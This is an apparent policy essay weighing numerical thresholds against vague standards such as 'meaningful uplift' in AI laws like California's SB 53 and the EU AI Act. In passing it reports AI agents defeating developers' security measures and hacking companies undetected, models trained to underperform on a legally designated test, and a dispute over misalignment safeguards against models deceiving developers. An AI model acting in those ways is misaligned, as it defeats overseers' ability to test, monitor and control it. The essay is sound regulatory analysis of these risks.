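A legislature could avoid words such as "competently" and "meaningful" by writing a number into the law. American law does this for children's products, limiting lead to 100 parts per million in any part a child can reach. A manufacturer can test a toy before selling it and know whether the sale is lawful. A prosecutor cannot treat 80 parts per million as a violation, even if they dislike the manufacturer. Competitors face the same limit, and anyone with access to a laboratory can check the result cheaply.

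These advantages matter more to a frontier developer than to most businesses. It must pay to train a model before it can test how much the model helps anyone. It may also be on bad terms with the official who decides whether the help was "meaningful", as xAI feared in Colorado. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a paper on certifying AI systems, says that no major regulatory framework has specified acceptable risk in measurable terms or explained how to verify compliance.

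A developer can protect itself from favouritism by staying under a numerical limit, which is impossible if an official decides afterwards where the limit was. Some favouritism can remain even with a number. If most developers exceed the limit, an official can still choose which of them to pursue, just as police choose among speeding drivers.

After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Governor Newsom asked three academics to lead a study of how California should govern AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised legislators choosing a threshold to consider how early a developer can determine the quantity it uses, whether people agree on how to measure that quantity, and whether outsiders can verify it. SB 53 later directed the state's Department of Technology to consider much the same questions in its annual review. Of the numbers legislators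 have considered, training computation best meets these criteria but has the least to do with uplift.

### Training computation

A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. A common way to estimate the number of operations in a training run is to multiply the number of parameters in the model (its adjustable numbers) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26.

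*Training Compute Thresholds*, published by GovAI, argues that computation is the best available way to choose which general-purpose models deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capability, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. Developers have to budget for computation, so they know roughly how much a run will use before training starts. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, written for the European Commission's research centre, propose that developers notify the authorities when they commit the resources for a run. They add that developers need more clarity about what counts as reasonable certainty that a run will exceed the threshold, so the numerical rule would still depend partly on a verbal standard.

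Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU and American regimes relied on companies' own compute figures, with no independent technical check. But cloud providers keep billing records of the chips and hours each customer uses. A court could use these records to determine whether a run took 9 × 10^25 or 11 × 10^25 operations, but it would have no comparable record for deciding whether uplift was meaningful.

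The main weakness is that computation measures what went into a model, not what the model can do. Distillation, which trains a small model on the answers of a large one, can pass on much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the computation. California's count includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by a developer on an existing model, so a company can't avoid the threshold by splitting training into stages. But Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, warn that the definition may miss distilled models. The small model is new, and nothing in the definition clearly adds the large model's computation to its total.

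The thresholds also ignore the computation a model does when someone uses it. A model can attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer, or reason at length before replying. In his later paper on this gap, Ansari gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass, but might take only 10^24 in one that uses more computation on each question. A legislature could not easily count this extra computation before release, because users may decide how much of it to pay for.

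*The Closing Window* (2026) also cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A capability that once took 10^26 operations would drop below the EU's threshold in about two years at the slow rate, and in less than seven months at the fast rate. The paper concludes that thresholds must come down, and that they would stop working altogether if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

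In July 2025, France and Germany were pressing for the opposite change, a higher threshold that would ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. That March, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* had placed 10^25 operations at the frontier and 10^26 above it. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that "tens of models" were expected to pass 10^25 in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. Erben and colleagues have recommended a threshold of 10^26, according to Ansari.

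Both groups of critics can be right, because the laws have different targets. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so its compute threshold should rise as those models grow. A law about biological weapons targets a fixed ability, so its threshold should fall as models need less compute to reach that ability. California attached a compute threshold to a law about fixed harms. As compute budgets grow and training becomes more efficient, that law will probably cover more models overall but also miss more of the dangerous ones.

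A legislature can let regulators reach models below the threshold. ESM3, the protein-design model, took 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, but Qureshi and colleagues argue that the Commission should use its power under the EU AI Act's *Article 51* to designate it anyway. Exceeding the threshold creates only a presumption of high-impact capabilities, and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a model must also present "systemic risk", which the act defines separately in words. The EU's threshold therefore gives developers a good indication of whether the rules apply to them, but no guarantee. California's threshold gives them more certainty because the state has no power to designate smaller models, but that also means it protects the public less.

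*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) includes a similar backstop in its proposed rules for papers submitted to a leading AI conference. The rules would cover any model above the EU or California threshold, and any other model if the paper presents evidence of dangerous capabilities such as weapons uplift. The second condition addresses developers who train a small but dangerous model to stay under the threshold. It suits a conference because reviewers can ask authors for more detail, but in a statute it would bring back the undefined term that the number was supposed to replace.

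The California working group (Bommasani and colleagues) concluded that legislators should not rely on training computation alone. If they use it at all, it may work best as a first filter that is easy to apply, to find developers that deserve a closer look. Later work has mostly strengthened that conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites early thresholds based on pre-training, the first and once dominant stage of training, as an example of how a proxy can fail. Reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use have since become more important.

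Brundage and colleagues instead define frontier AI as general-purpose systems whose performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. That definition updates automatically, but its scope depends on the pace of progress, because more systems can beat last year's best when progress is fast than when it is slow. A developer also cannot tell whether it is covered without measuring its competitors' models.

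### Casualty and damage figures

SB 53's figures of more than 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage set how severe a disaster must be for the law to cover it. A court can check them after the event, but they don't set how likely the disaster must be or how much the model must contribute to it. California used only the word "material" and its variants to define those two requirements.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a fuller measure, expected harm. For each type of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts in a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm each success would cause. The harm attributable to AI is the total across all types of attack with AI, minus the total without it. California's figures set a minimum for the harm from one success but leave out the number of attempts and the chance of success.

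Suppose three models would each lead to one attempted attack a year that would not otherwise happen.

| Model | Chance of success | Casualties if it succeeds | Expected casualties per year | Reaches California's casualty figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10 | 60 | 6 | Yes |
| B | 9 in 10 | 40 | 36 | No |
| C | 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 100 | Yes |

Model B is six times as dangerous as model A by this measure, yet only A reaches the casualty figure. Model C is the most dangerous of the three, but a court might decide that a 1 in 10,000 chance is not a "material risk", and the casualty figure would not help it make that decision.

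The damage figure has a similar gap. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that raised the total by 1% would add $5 billion in damage a year. If that damage came from thousands of small thefts, no single incident would come near $1 billion, and none of it would count under the law.

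A legislature could fill these gaps by limiting expected harm, for example to one additional casualty a year. The limit would be exact, but a developer would have to estimate the number of attackers and their chances of success to know whether it complied. The paper's own calculation for cyberattacks uses illustrative values. It also multiplies the result by a factor for how the developer releases the model, set at 1 for public access through the company's servers, lower for restricted access, and potentially higher for open weights. The paper finds the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support any number. Two careful developers could therefore reach very different totals for the same model, much as they can now disagree about whether its uplift is meaningful.

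Casualty and damage figures are still worth including in a law because they exclude trivial harms. But a number for the model's contribution has to come from another source, most obviously an experiment that tests what people can do with the model.

### A measured effect on users

The example statute could read as follows:

> A developer may not release a model if the success rate on the designated laboratory exercise is at least 10 percentage points higher for novices using the model with its safeguards on than for novices using only the internet.

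The 10-point figure comes from Amazon's definition of material uplift. This version specifies the comparison, the user, the task, the safeguards and the size of the effect. The developer whose users succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 10% with the internet, could release its model without needing a lawyer to interpret "meaningful". If the legislature also defined "novice" and specified how to run the trial, little of the vagueness objection would remain.

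A limit on uplift would work less well than the limit on lead in toys, though. A toy's lead content can be measured from the toy alone, but uplift depends on the people in the trial and on the alternatives, which keep improving.

Suppose a new model's users succeed 22% of the time and the internet group 10%. The effect is 12 points, so the release is unlawful. A year later, search engines give better answers, and 16% of the internet group succeed. The same model now has an effect of 6 points and is lawful, although it helps an attacker as much as before. The legislature could prevent this by always comparing models with the tools available in a certain year, as OpenAI does in its own framework. But the law would then keep banning models long after anyone could download something just as good.

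That could happen within months. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Neither estimate concerns biology, but if the gap there is similar, a fixed comparison would soon restrict developers without keeping much from attackers, unless the law also stopped the open-weight releases.

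Developers could also game an exact limit by running small trials. Amazon's definition requires a result that is both large and statistically significant, and small trials seldom produce significant results. If a model raised success from 10% to 30%, double the legal limit, a trial with 20 people in each group would detect the effect about a third of the time at best. The developer would need at least 60 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. A legislature that copied Amazon's test without setting a minimum trial size would give developers a reason to run small ones.

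The legislature could instead require the developer to show that the effect is below 10 points. An inconclusive trial would then count against release, so developers would have a reason to run larger ones. But even if a model gave no help, and 10% of participants succeeded with or without it, the developer would need about 140 people in each group for an 80% chance of showing that the effect is below the limit. The total is nearly twice the number of people in Hong and colleagues' eight-week laboratory trial. A company with billions in revenue could afford this, but a university laboratory probably could not.

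A developer could also train its model to perform badly on the designated exercise. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars, whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A regulator could keep the exercise secret or change it often, but developers would then have less notice of what they had to pass.

The argument over what "meaningful" means would become an argument over which exercise to use as the test. Judging by the trials of February 2026, a legislature that chose computer-based biology problems might ban most capable models, while one that chose the whole laboratory sequence might ban none. Defenders of numbers can fairly reply that this argument is an improvement, because it would happen once, in public, before anyone had broken the law. Even a poorly chosen test could satisfy the vagueness doctrine, which requires only that the law be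 clear.

### Benchmark scores

A regulator could avoid the cost of recruiting people by testing the model alone. Another study in the Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* describes how this might work for the EU's "high-impact capabilities". The proposed test combines several science, mathematics and programming benchmarks into one score. Principal components analysis, a statistical method, sets the weights so that the score best captures the differences between models. Any model that scores above a reference model would count as having high-impact capabilities.

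The weights come from data, but the regulator would choose the reference model on legal, policy and risk grounds. That choice determines whom the law covers, and it cannot be made by formula. Once the regulator announced the reference model, a developer could calculate its own model's score, which the phrase "most advanced" does not allow. The method measures general ability, so its scores would be weak evidence of how much a model could help someone with a weapon.

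Benchmarks go out of date quickly. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had a best score of about 5% when it launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A legal limit of 50% on that test would have covered no model at first, and 14 months later the test could hardly distinguish among the best ones. The Commission spent much of the same period considering whether to change one number in Article 51. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that relying fully on benchmarks lacks legal certainty because they date so quickly. It supports using computation for now, as an imperfect measure.

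A score also depends on how the developer runs the test. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) notes that testing models with a fixed budget of computation can understate their abilities or change their ranking. Faulty questions and incidental changes in wording can also change a score when the model's ability is the same. A developer whose model is close to a limit would have an incentive to allow it only one short attempt at each question, so the law would have to specify the number of attempts, the time allowed and the tools available.

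*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) rejects evaluations as the primary threshold because they cannot account for every risk an advanced system might pose. That is a good reason to prefer computation in a law about unknown dangers, but a weaker one in a law about biological weapons, where the legislature knows which danger it wants to test for. The California working group considered thresholds based on risk evaluations promising because they match what such a law is meant to prevent, but it could not say which evaluations were trustworthy enough. Four months later, Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025), in another study for the Commission's research centre, still saw a need to develop robust and standardised safety benchmarks.

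### Numbers for coverage and words for duties

California and the EU both use numbers to decide which developers their laws cover, and define those developers' duties with terms such as "materially contribute" or "systemic risk".

This arrangement uses computation as the first filter, as Bommasani and colleagues recommended, and it solves a practical problem with vague coverage. They point to an earlier AI policy in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them. The result was widespread "null compliance", in which outsiders could not tell whether a silent company was exempt or breaking the rules. A developer that has trained a model with 10^26 operations would find it much harder to claim that the law does not apply to it.

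The group thought the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a small company can build an influential and risky model, so it cautioned against generic measures of company size, such as number of employees. California departed from this advice in SB 53, which reserves its heaviest duties for companies with high revenue. A small company with a dangerous model would escape most of them. The group also wanted governments to be able to replace a metric, not only adjust its value. The Commission can amend the EU's threshold and add benchmarks by delegated act, but California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature.

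A crude numerical threshold for deciding what a law covers is tolerable if the duties are light. Brundage and colleagues observe that people differ over which mistake they would rather accept, burdening a harmless developer or missing a dangerous one. If the duty is to publish a safety framework, the developer of a harmless model that is covered by mistake only has to do some extra paperwork. Mistakes are now more serious in the EU. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and impose fines. Under a ban on release, a mistake about coverage could keep a harmless model off the market.

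The compromise answers the part of the vagueness objection about coverage. Suppose the example statute applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A student who modifies a small open-weight model would no longer have to worry about the statute, and the attorney general would have far fewer targets. The remaining developers would be large businesses of the kind Justice Marshall expected to consult the law before acting, so a court might be more willing to apply the lenient test from *Hoffman Estates*.

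But a large developer whose users succeeded 15% of the time would know that the statute covered it without knowing whether it could release the model. The company in *Connally* had a similar problem. It built bridges for Oklahoma, so it was clearly a state contractor, but the Supreme Court struck down the wage law because the company could not tell what it had to pay.

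## The case for standards applied case by case

People who prefer standards accept that a developer with a borderline result will face some doubt. They argue that a legislature can't remove that doubt with more detailed rules, because it doesn't yet know which cases will arise or how it would want to handle them.

### Open texture

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made this argument with an imagined rule that bans vehicles from a public park. A car is clearly a vehicle, but people could argue about a bicycle, a toy car or an aeroplane. Hart called the clear cases the core of the word and the doubtful ones its penumbra. He thought all general words have a penumbra, and called this feature of language open texture. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the research institute LawAI, adds that new technology creates new doubtful cases, since whoever wrote the rule may never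 have seen an electric wheelchair or a drone.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart gave two reasons why better drafting cannot solve the problem. Legislators can't foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't decided what they want in situations they never imagined. Legislators who ban vehicles to keep a park quiet, for example, haven't decided whether a child's enjoyment of an electric toy car is worth the noise. Hart thought that where cases vary widely in ways that matter, a legislature does better to enact a standard, such as a "fair rate" or "due care", and let agencies or courts work out what it requires.

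California's legislators have already failed to foresee an important case. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, lists the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report, but it counts a loss of control over a model only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. By September, the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) was describing AI agents that had defeated their developers' security measures and hacked other companies, sometimes undetected for months, and it asked for advice on widening the definition to cover such incidents.

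Legislators have probably not decided exactly what they want a rule on uplift to achieve. A legislature that bans "meaningful uplift" wants to stop biological weapons, but it has presumably not decided how much help for vaccine researchers it would give up to prevent an additional 5% of novices from completing a laboratory exercise.

Hart's account is a good defence of the word "meaningful", which, like any other word, has a core of clear cases and a penumbra of borderline ones. But it does little to defend the example statute's failure to specify a comparison, because that omits part of the rule.

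### The cost of writing a law and the cost of applying it

Louis Kaplow, an economist and law professor at Harvard, compared the costs of rules and standards in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule takes more work to write because lawmakers have to investigate the subject and decide what the law requires before anyone acts. Applying a standard takes more work because lawyers have to predict what a court will decide, and the court then has to investigate the subject itself. A rule is therefore usually better when the same question comes up often, as with speeding. When cases are rare or differ widely, a standard is usually better because lawmakers writing a rule would waste effort settling questions that may never arise.

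Suppose, using invented figures, that a numerical rule for uplift costs $20 million more to write than a standard, including pilot trials and hearings, and that applying the standard costs $1 million more per release than applying the rule. The rule pays for itself after 20 releases, which takes two years if the developers covered by the law make ten major releases a year between them. But if models change so fast that the rule needs replacing every year, each version costs an extra $20 million and saves only $10 million, so the rule never pays for itself.

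These figures probably overstate the case for a rule. Applying a numerical limit on uplift would still require a trial with hundreds of people, so a rule might save much less than $1 million per release. The cases also vary a good deal, since a chatbot, a protein-design model and an open-weight model could each help an attacker in a different way. Under Kaplow's analysis, a standard is the better choice for a few large developers in a fast-changing field.

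The same argument favors a clear rule for everyone except frontier developers. The example statute also covers people who modify open-weight models, and they far outnumber frontier developers. Few could afford a lawyer's opinion on what "meaningful" means, so a clear rule would save them a lot, and a compute threshold could exempt most of them.

Standards have a more serious drawback when the harm is irreversible. A court usually decides what a standard requires after the defendant has acted. If it rules two years after a release that the uplift was meaningful, it can fine the developer, but it can't recover a model that people have already downloaded.

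### Too few cases to make precedents

Kaplow recognised that a standard can become more like a rule as courts decide cases, because people can learn from each decision what the law requires. "Reasonable care" has a fairly settled meaning in many situations because courts have ruled on so many accidents. Judges can also correct their mistakes if cases keep coming. In 1927 the Supreme Court held that a driver who couldn't tell whether a train was coming had to stop at the crossing and, if necessary, get out and look. Seven years later it abandoned this as a general rule, because getting out may be useless or even more dangerous than staying in the car.

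There may never be enough uplift cases for courts to clarify the standard. The small number of releases keeps the cost of applying a standard low, but it also makes lawsuits rare, and only the state attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. Companies may prefer to settle, as Character.AI did in *Garcia*. A ruling on one model may also be of little use in judging a model released two years later with different abilities and safeguards.

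Courts can take a long time to clarify a law, even on a common subject. The main federal law against hacking makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization". LawAI notes that the law's wording, read literally, could make criminals of people who share a password with a partner or check social media at work. Courts eventually adopted narrower readings, but only after prosecutors had charged several people for breaking a website's terms of service or an employer's computer policy. Those defendants had to face prosecution before the law was clear enough for others to rely on.

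This is the best objection to leaving "meaningful uplift" to the courts, but it doesn't require a legislature to set a numerical threshold. There are other ways to make the standard more specific, and most don't depend on a lawsuit.

### Other ways to give a standard content

Some ways of giving a standard content do more to provide fair notice than to limit arbitrary enforcement.

| Source of content | Does it give notice? | Does it limit arbitrary enforcement? |
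|---|---|---|
| Court decisions | To later developers, but not to the first one sued | Partly: officials must follow the ruling but still choose whom to sue |
| Agency guidance | Yes, if it comes before the release | Only if the agency has to follow it |
| List of factors | A little | A little: officials must explain their decisions but can choose the weights |
| Advisory opinions | Yes, to the developer that asks | Only if they bind the agency and it publishes them |
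| Industry consensus | Yes, if the consensus is real | Little, unless the law adopts it |
| Safe harbour | Yes, for those who qualify | Yes, for those who qualify |

Agency guidance is the quickest way to set a baseline for comparison when a standard lacks one. A regulator could simply announce that it will compare models with the internet. But if it can change that baseline after a model is released, the developer is in the same position as Fox and ABC, which the Federal Communications Commission penalised under a policy it adopted after their broadcasts. Guidance therefore works best when the law forbids the agency from applying a new interpretation to past conduct.

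A developer who has a list of factors knows what evidence to collect, but not what the result will be. Two officials can give different weights to factors such as the size of the effect and the quality of the trial. But a list does make favouritism easier to expose, because an official who treats two similar companies differently has to identify a factor that distinguishes them.

Advisory opinions suit a field with few companies, since an agency could realistically answer every request. The US Justice Department runs such a scheme for the federal law against bribing foreign officials. It must answer within 30 days, and a favourable answer creates a presumption that the company's plan is lawful. Yet companies have used the scheme only a few dozen times since 1980, presumably because they have to describe their plans to the officials who might prosecute them. An AI developer with an embarrassing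 trial result might hesitate for the same reason.

Industry consensus can give a term a technical meaning, which the Court in *Connally* was willing to accept. But companies can also agree on a meaning that suits them. Justin Curl, a law student who advises New Mexico's attorney general on technology, argues in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (2025) that if courts judge "reasonable measures" by what most companies already do, companies have little reason to do more. Courts don't have to accept common practice, however. In a 1932 case about barges lost in a storm, a federal appeals court held that the tugs towing them should have had working radios, although most tug owners did not supply them. This protects the public, but it also means that a company can't fully rely on common practice.

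A safe harbour is a provision that treats people who take listed steps as having complied. The standard stays as vague as before, but it no longer endangers developers who take the steps, so a safe harbour helps with both notice and arbitrary enforcement. The steps are still a rule, though, and rules can go out of date. In 1992 Congress created a safe harbour for people who copied music at home, along with detailed requirements for digital audio tape recorders, which it expected to become common but which never did. A few years later, as LawAI recounts, a court held that an early MP3 player fell outside the act because it copied music from a computer's hard drive, and admitted that this reading would largely defeat the act. A safe harbour for uplift would therefore need to give someone the power to replace its listed steps.

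### What California officials have defined

Curl wanted officials to provide content before anyone sued. Otherwise, he predicted, companies would guess, courts would issue conflicting rulings, and clarity would take years. He listed four terms in California's recent AI laws and the officials who could explain them:

- "frontier model" in SB 53 (the Department of Technology)
- "reasonable measures" to keep chatbots from producing sexual content for minors (the Office of Suicide Prevention)
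- "technically feasible" detection of AI-generated content (the attorney general)
- when the creator of a sexual deepfake "reasonably should know" that the person shown did not consent (the attorney general)

The first term shows that even a numerical threshold can need interpretation. When a company fine-tunes another company's open-weight model, SB 53 appears to count the computation used to train the original. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, and Curl thinks it might technically become a frontier developer by adapting Qwen for customer service. Alibaba did not disclose how much computation it used to train Qwen, so neither Airbnb nor the state could easily check. Curl suggested limiting the term to companies with a substantial AI development business, which would replace this uncertainty with a milder one.

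Neither Curl's list nor the Department of Technology's annual review includes "expert-level assistance" or "materially contribute". The department's first review is due by 1 January 2027.

In 2026 California did more to decide who would check developers than to define these words. On 9 September, Governor Newsom signed two auditing laws (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 requires a register of AI auditors by 2029. OpenAI supported both laws, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing.

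Nine days later, Newsom issued an executive order requiring the state's Government Operations Agency to publish application procedures and criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027. The order also called for recommendations on having verifiers check developers' safety frameworks and on updating the definition of critical safety incidents, the only definition it listed.

The agency's recommendations would go much further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced them on 18 November. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, instead of letting them set their own, and would require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. These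 are proposals, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the legislature and his successor will decide what becomes of them. None of them defines "expert-level assistance", but state baseline standards could make the phrase less important because developers would have specific requirements to meet.

### Standards that companies write for themselves

For now, California holds large developers to their own safety frameworks, so those developers determine much of what its law requires. This has some advantages, because a company knows its own models and can update its framework faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

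The weakness is that a company can repeat the statute's wording without making it any clearer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* copies the statute's phrase when it includes among its severe risks that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

A company's more specific promises can also be unclear, as a dispute over OpenAI showed within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI published a safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, a new coding model and the first it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards at that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without one set of those safeguards, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

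The missing safeguards concern misalignment, meaning that a model might deceive its developers or work against them. The disputed wording is in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For models with High cybersecurity capability, one column lists required safeguards, including "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". The column contains no other condition.

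The column beside it describes the risks. One is that, "[i]n conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model able to bypass OpenAI's technical controls could prevent the company from tracking other dangers. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

OpenAI argued that the condition in the risk column also applies to the safeguards. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it called its existing wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only for models with both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

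The critics have the better reading, though OpenAI's has some support. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests reading each safeguard together with the risk beside it. But a reader would naturally look in that column for OpenAI's duties, and the requirement there depends only on High capability and large-scale internal use. Another table in the framework also says that a model with High capability in any tracked category needs a misalignment safeguards report. That sentence appears in the entry for long-range autonomy, so OpenAI could again argue that the condition is implied.

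The answer matters because OpenAI did not claim to have met the stricter requirement. In its system card, OpenAI acknowledges that it monitored internal use after the fact, and that this monitoring was therefore inadequate for a safeguards report on the risks of internal deployment.

Even on OpenAI's reading, someone has to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. The company admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes and the judgement of internal experts. The evidence in its own report is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in an outside firm's test of multi-stage cyber operations. But OpenAI described the model's performance in simulated attacks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw it make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours.

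OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, yet it treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy without a reliable way to rule such autonomy out. The framework does not clearly forbid handling the two uncertainties differently. A framework that specified who bears the burden of proof would have prevented much of the argument.

The disagreement over the table comes from ambiguity. Each reading is fairly precise, and one more clause in the safeguards column would have settled it. A court would still find it awkward, because it isn't obvious how judges should read a company document that a statute has made binding. They usually read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would help California, but they usually read an unclear penal law in favour of the accused, which would help OpenAI.

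No court has had to choose. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53, and the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards. The episode suggests that a company that writes its own standard has good notice of what the standard requires only if it writes carefully. Self-written standards do less to prevent arbitrary enforcement, because the attorney general can choose which company's ambiguities to pursue without explaining why he ignores the others.

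### The nonprofits' suit

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups asked a California court to apply a far broader standard to frontier AI. Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco Superior Court. In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they ask the court to freeze development of the most advanced models.

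The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint names five practices as unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of artificial general intelligence.

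Much of the complaint relies on the companies' own statements, including executives' warnings of catastrophe. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites recent incidents in which AI agents acted without human control, and argues that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent more harm. The alleged dangers include enabling cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the court might have to decide how much help with a weapon is too much, without even a phrase like "expert-level assistance" to guide it.

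A private plaintiff under this law can obtain an injunction but not a penalty for past conduct. This makes the lack of notice less of a problem, because the developers would learn what they must stop doing before anyone could punish them for continuing. The judge would have to write an order clear enough to obey. That would mean defining "the most advanced models" and, like a legislature, choosing whether to do so in numbers or in words.

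The plaintiffs must first show that they lost money or property because of the practices they challenge. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet this test by spending its own resources to counter a practice. The developers may also argue that SB 53 already governs frontier models. California courts will not find a practice unfair if the legislature has clearly permitted it, but a law that requires developers to disclose risks does not clearly permit them to take every risk they disclose. As of 13 November, no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had filed a response.

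A judge who granted the freeze would be setting national AI policy from a single lawsuit, which courts are often reluctant to do. Defenders of case-by-case standards usually have a much narrower question in mind.

### The example statute rewritten

A legislature could give judges that narrower question by keeping the word "meaningful" and settling most of what surrounds it. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons is a useful model, because it specifies both a comparison and a user. The example statute could do something similar:

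> (a) No developer shall release a model that it knows gives meaningful uplift to a novice seeking to make a biological weapon. A developer that deliberately avoids finding out counts as knowing.
>
> (b) Uplift is the help that the model gives a novice beyond what the novice could get from the internet without an AI model. Courts shall assess the model with its safeguards on, except those that users can remove.
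>
> (c) A novice is a person with a basic scientific education but no degree in biology and no laboratory experience with microbes.
>
> (d) In deciding whether uplift is meaningful, a court shall consider how much the model raises novices' success at laboratory tasks, whether it helps with the steps where novices usually fail, how deadly the weapon would be, and how strong the evidence is.
>
> (e) A developer does not break this law if, before release, an approved independent verifier tested the model by the state's published method and reported no meaningful uplift, and the developer withheld nothing relevant from the verifier.

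In the invented trial, part (b) rules out comparing the model with the existing open-weight model, so the developer whose users succeeded 15% of the time would have to start from the gain of 5 percentage points relative to the internet. Part (b) also settles whether to count safeguards that users of an open-weight model can remove.

The developer whose users succeeded 15% of the time still can't be sure whether a 5-point uplift is meaningful, but it now has two protections. The state would have to prove that the developer knew the uplift was meaningful, which would be difficult with such a result. The developer could also have a verifier resolve the doubt before release. A developer whose users succeeded 60% of the time would have neither protection, since its own data would prove that it knew and no honest verifier would approve the model. A company could not avoid liability by refusing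 to run a trial either, because part (a) covers deliberate ignorance.

This version would have a good chance of surviving a vagueness challenge, but its safe harbour moves much of the discretion from the attorney general to the verifiers. If developers choose and pay their verifiers, they may look for lenient ones. If the state assigns verifiers, an official could send a disfavoured company to the strictest one. Publishing the verifiers' reports would help expose either abuse, though parts of a report on biological weapons would have to stay secret.

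The comparison in part (b) will also become harder to make. Search engines now show AI-written answers and return many AI-written pages, so researchers may struggle to set up a control group that gets no help from AI. OpenAI's 2021 baseline avoids this problem in principle, but researchers can't easily give trial participants the internet as it was in 2021.

Opponents who think the statute is too weak could point out that it ignores uplift to experts, who may be the more likely attackers. The knowledge requirement would also let a developer release a dangerous model after an honest mistake. Opponents who think the statute is too strict could argue that the safe harbour would become a licence in practice, because few companies would risk a major release without a verifier's report. They could also repeat the First Amendment objection, which clearer wording does not resolve.

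## Whether unclear terms deter lawful model releases

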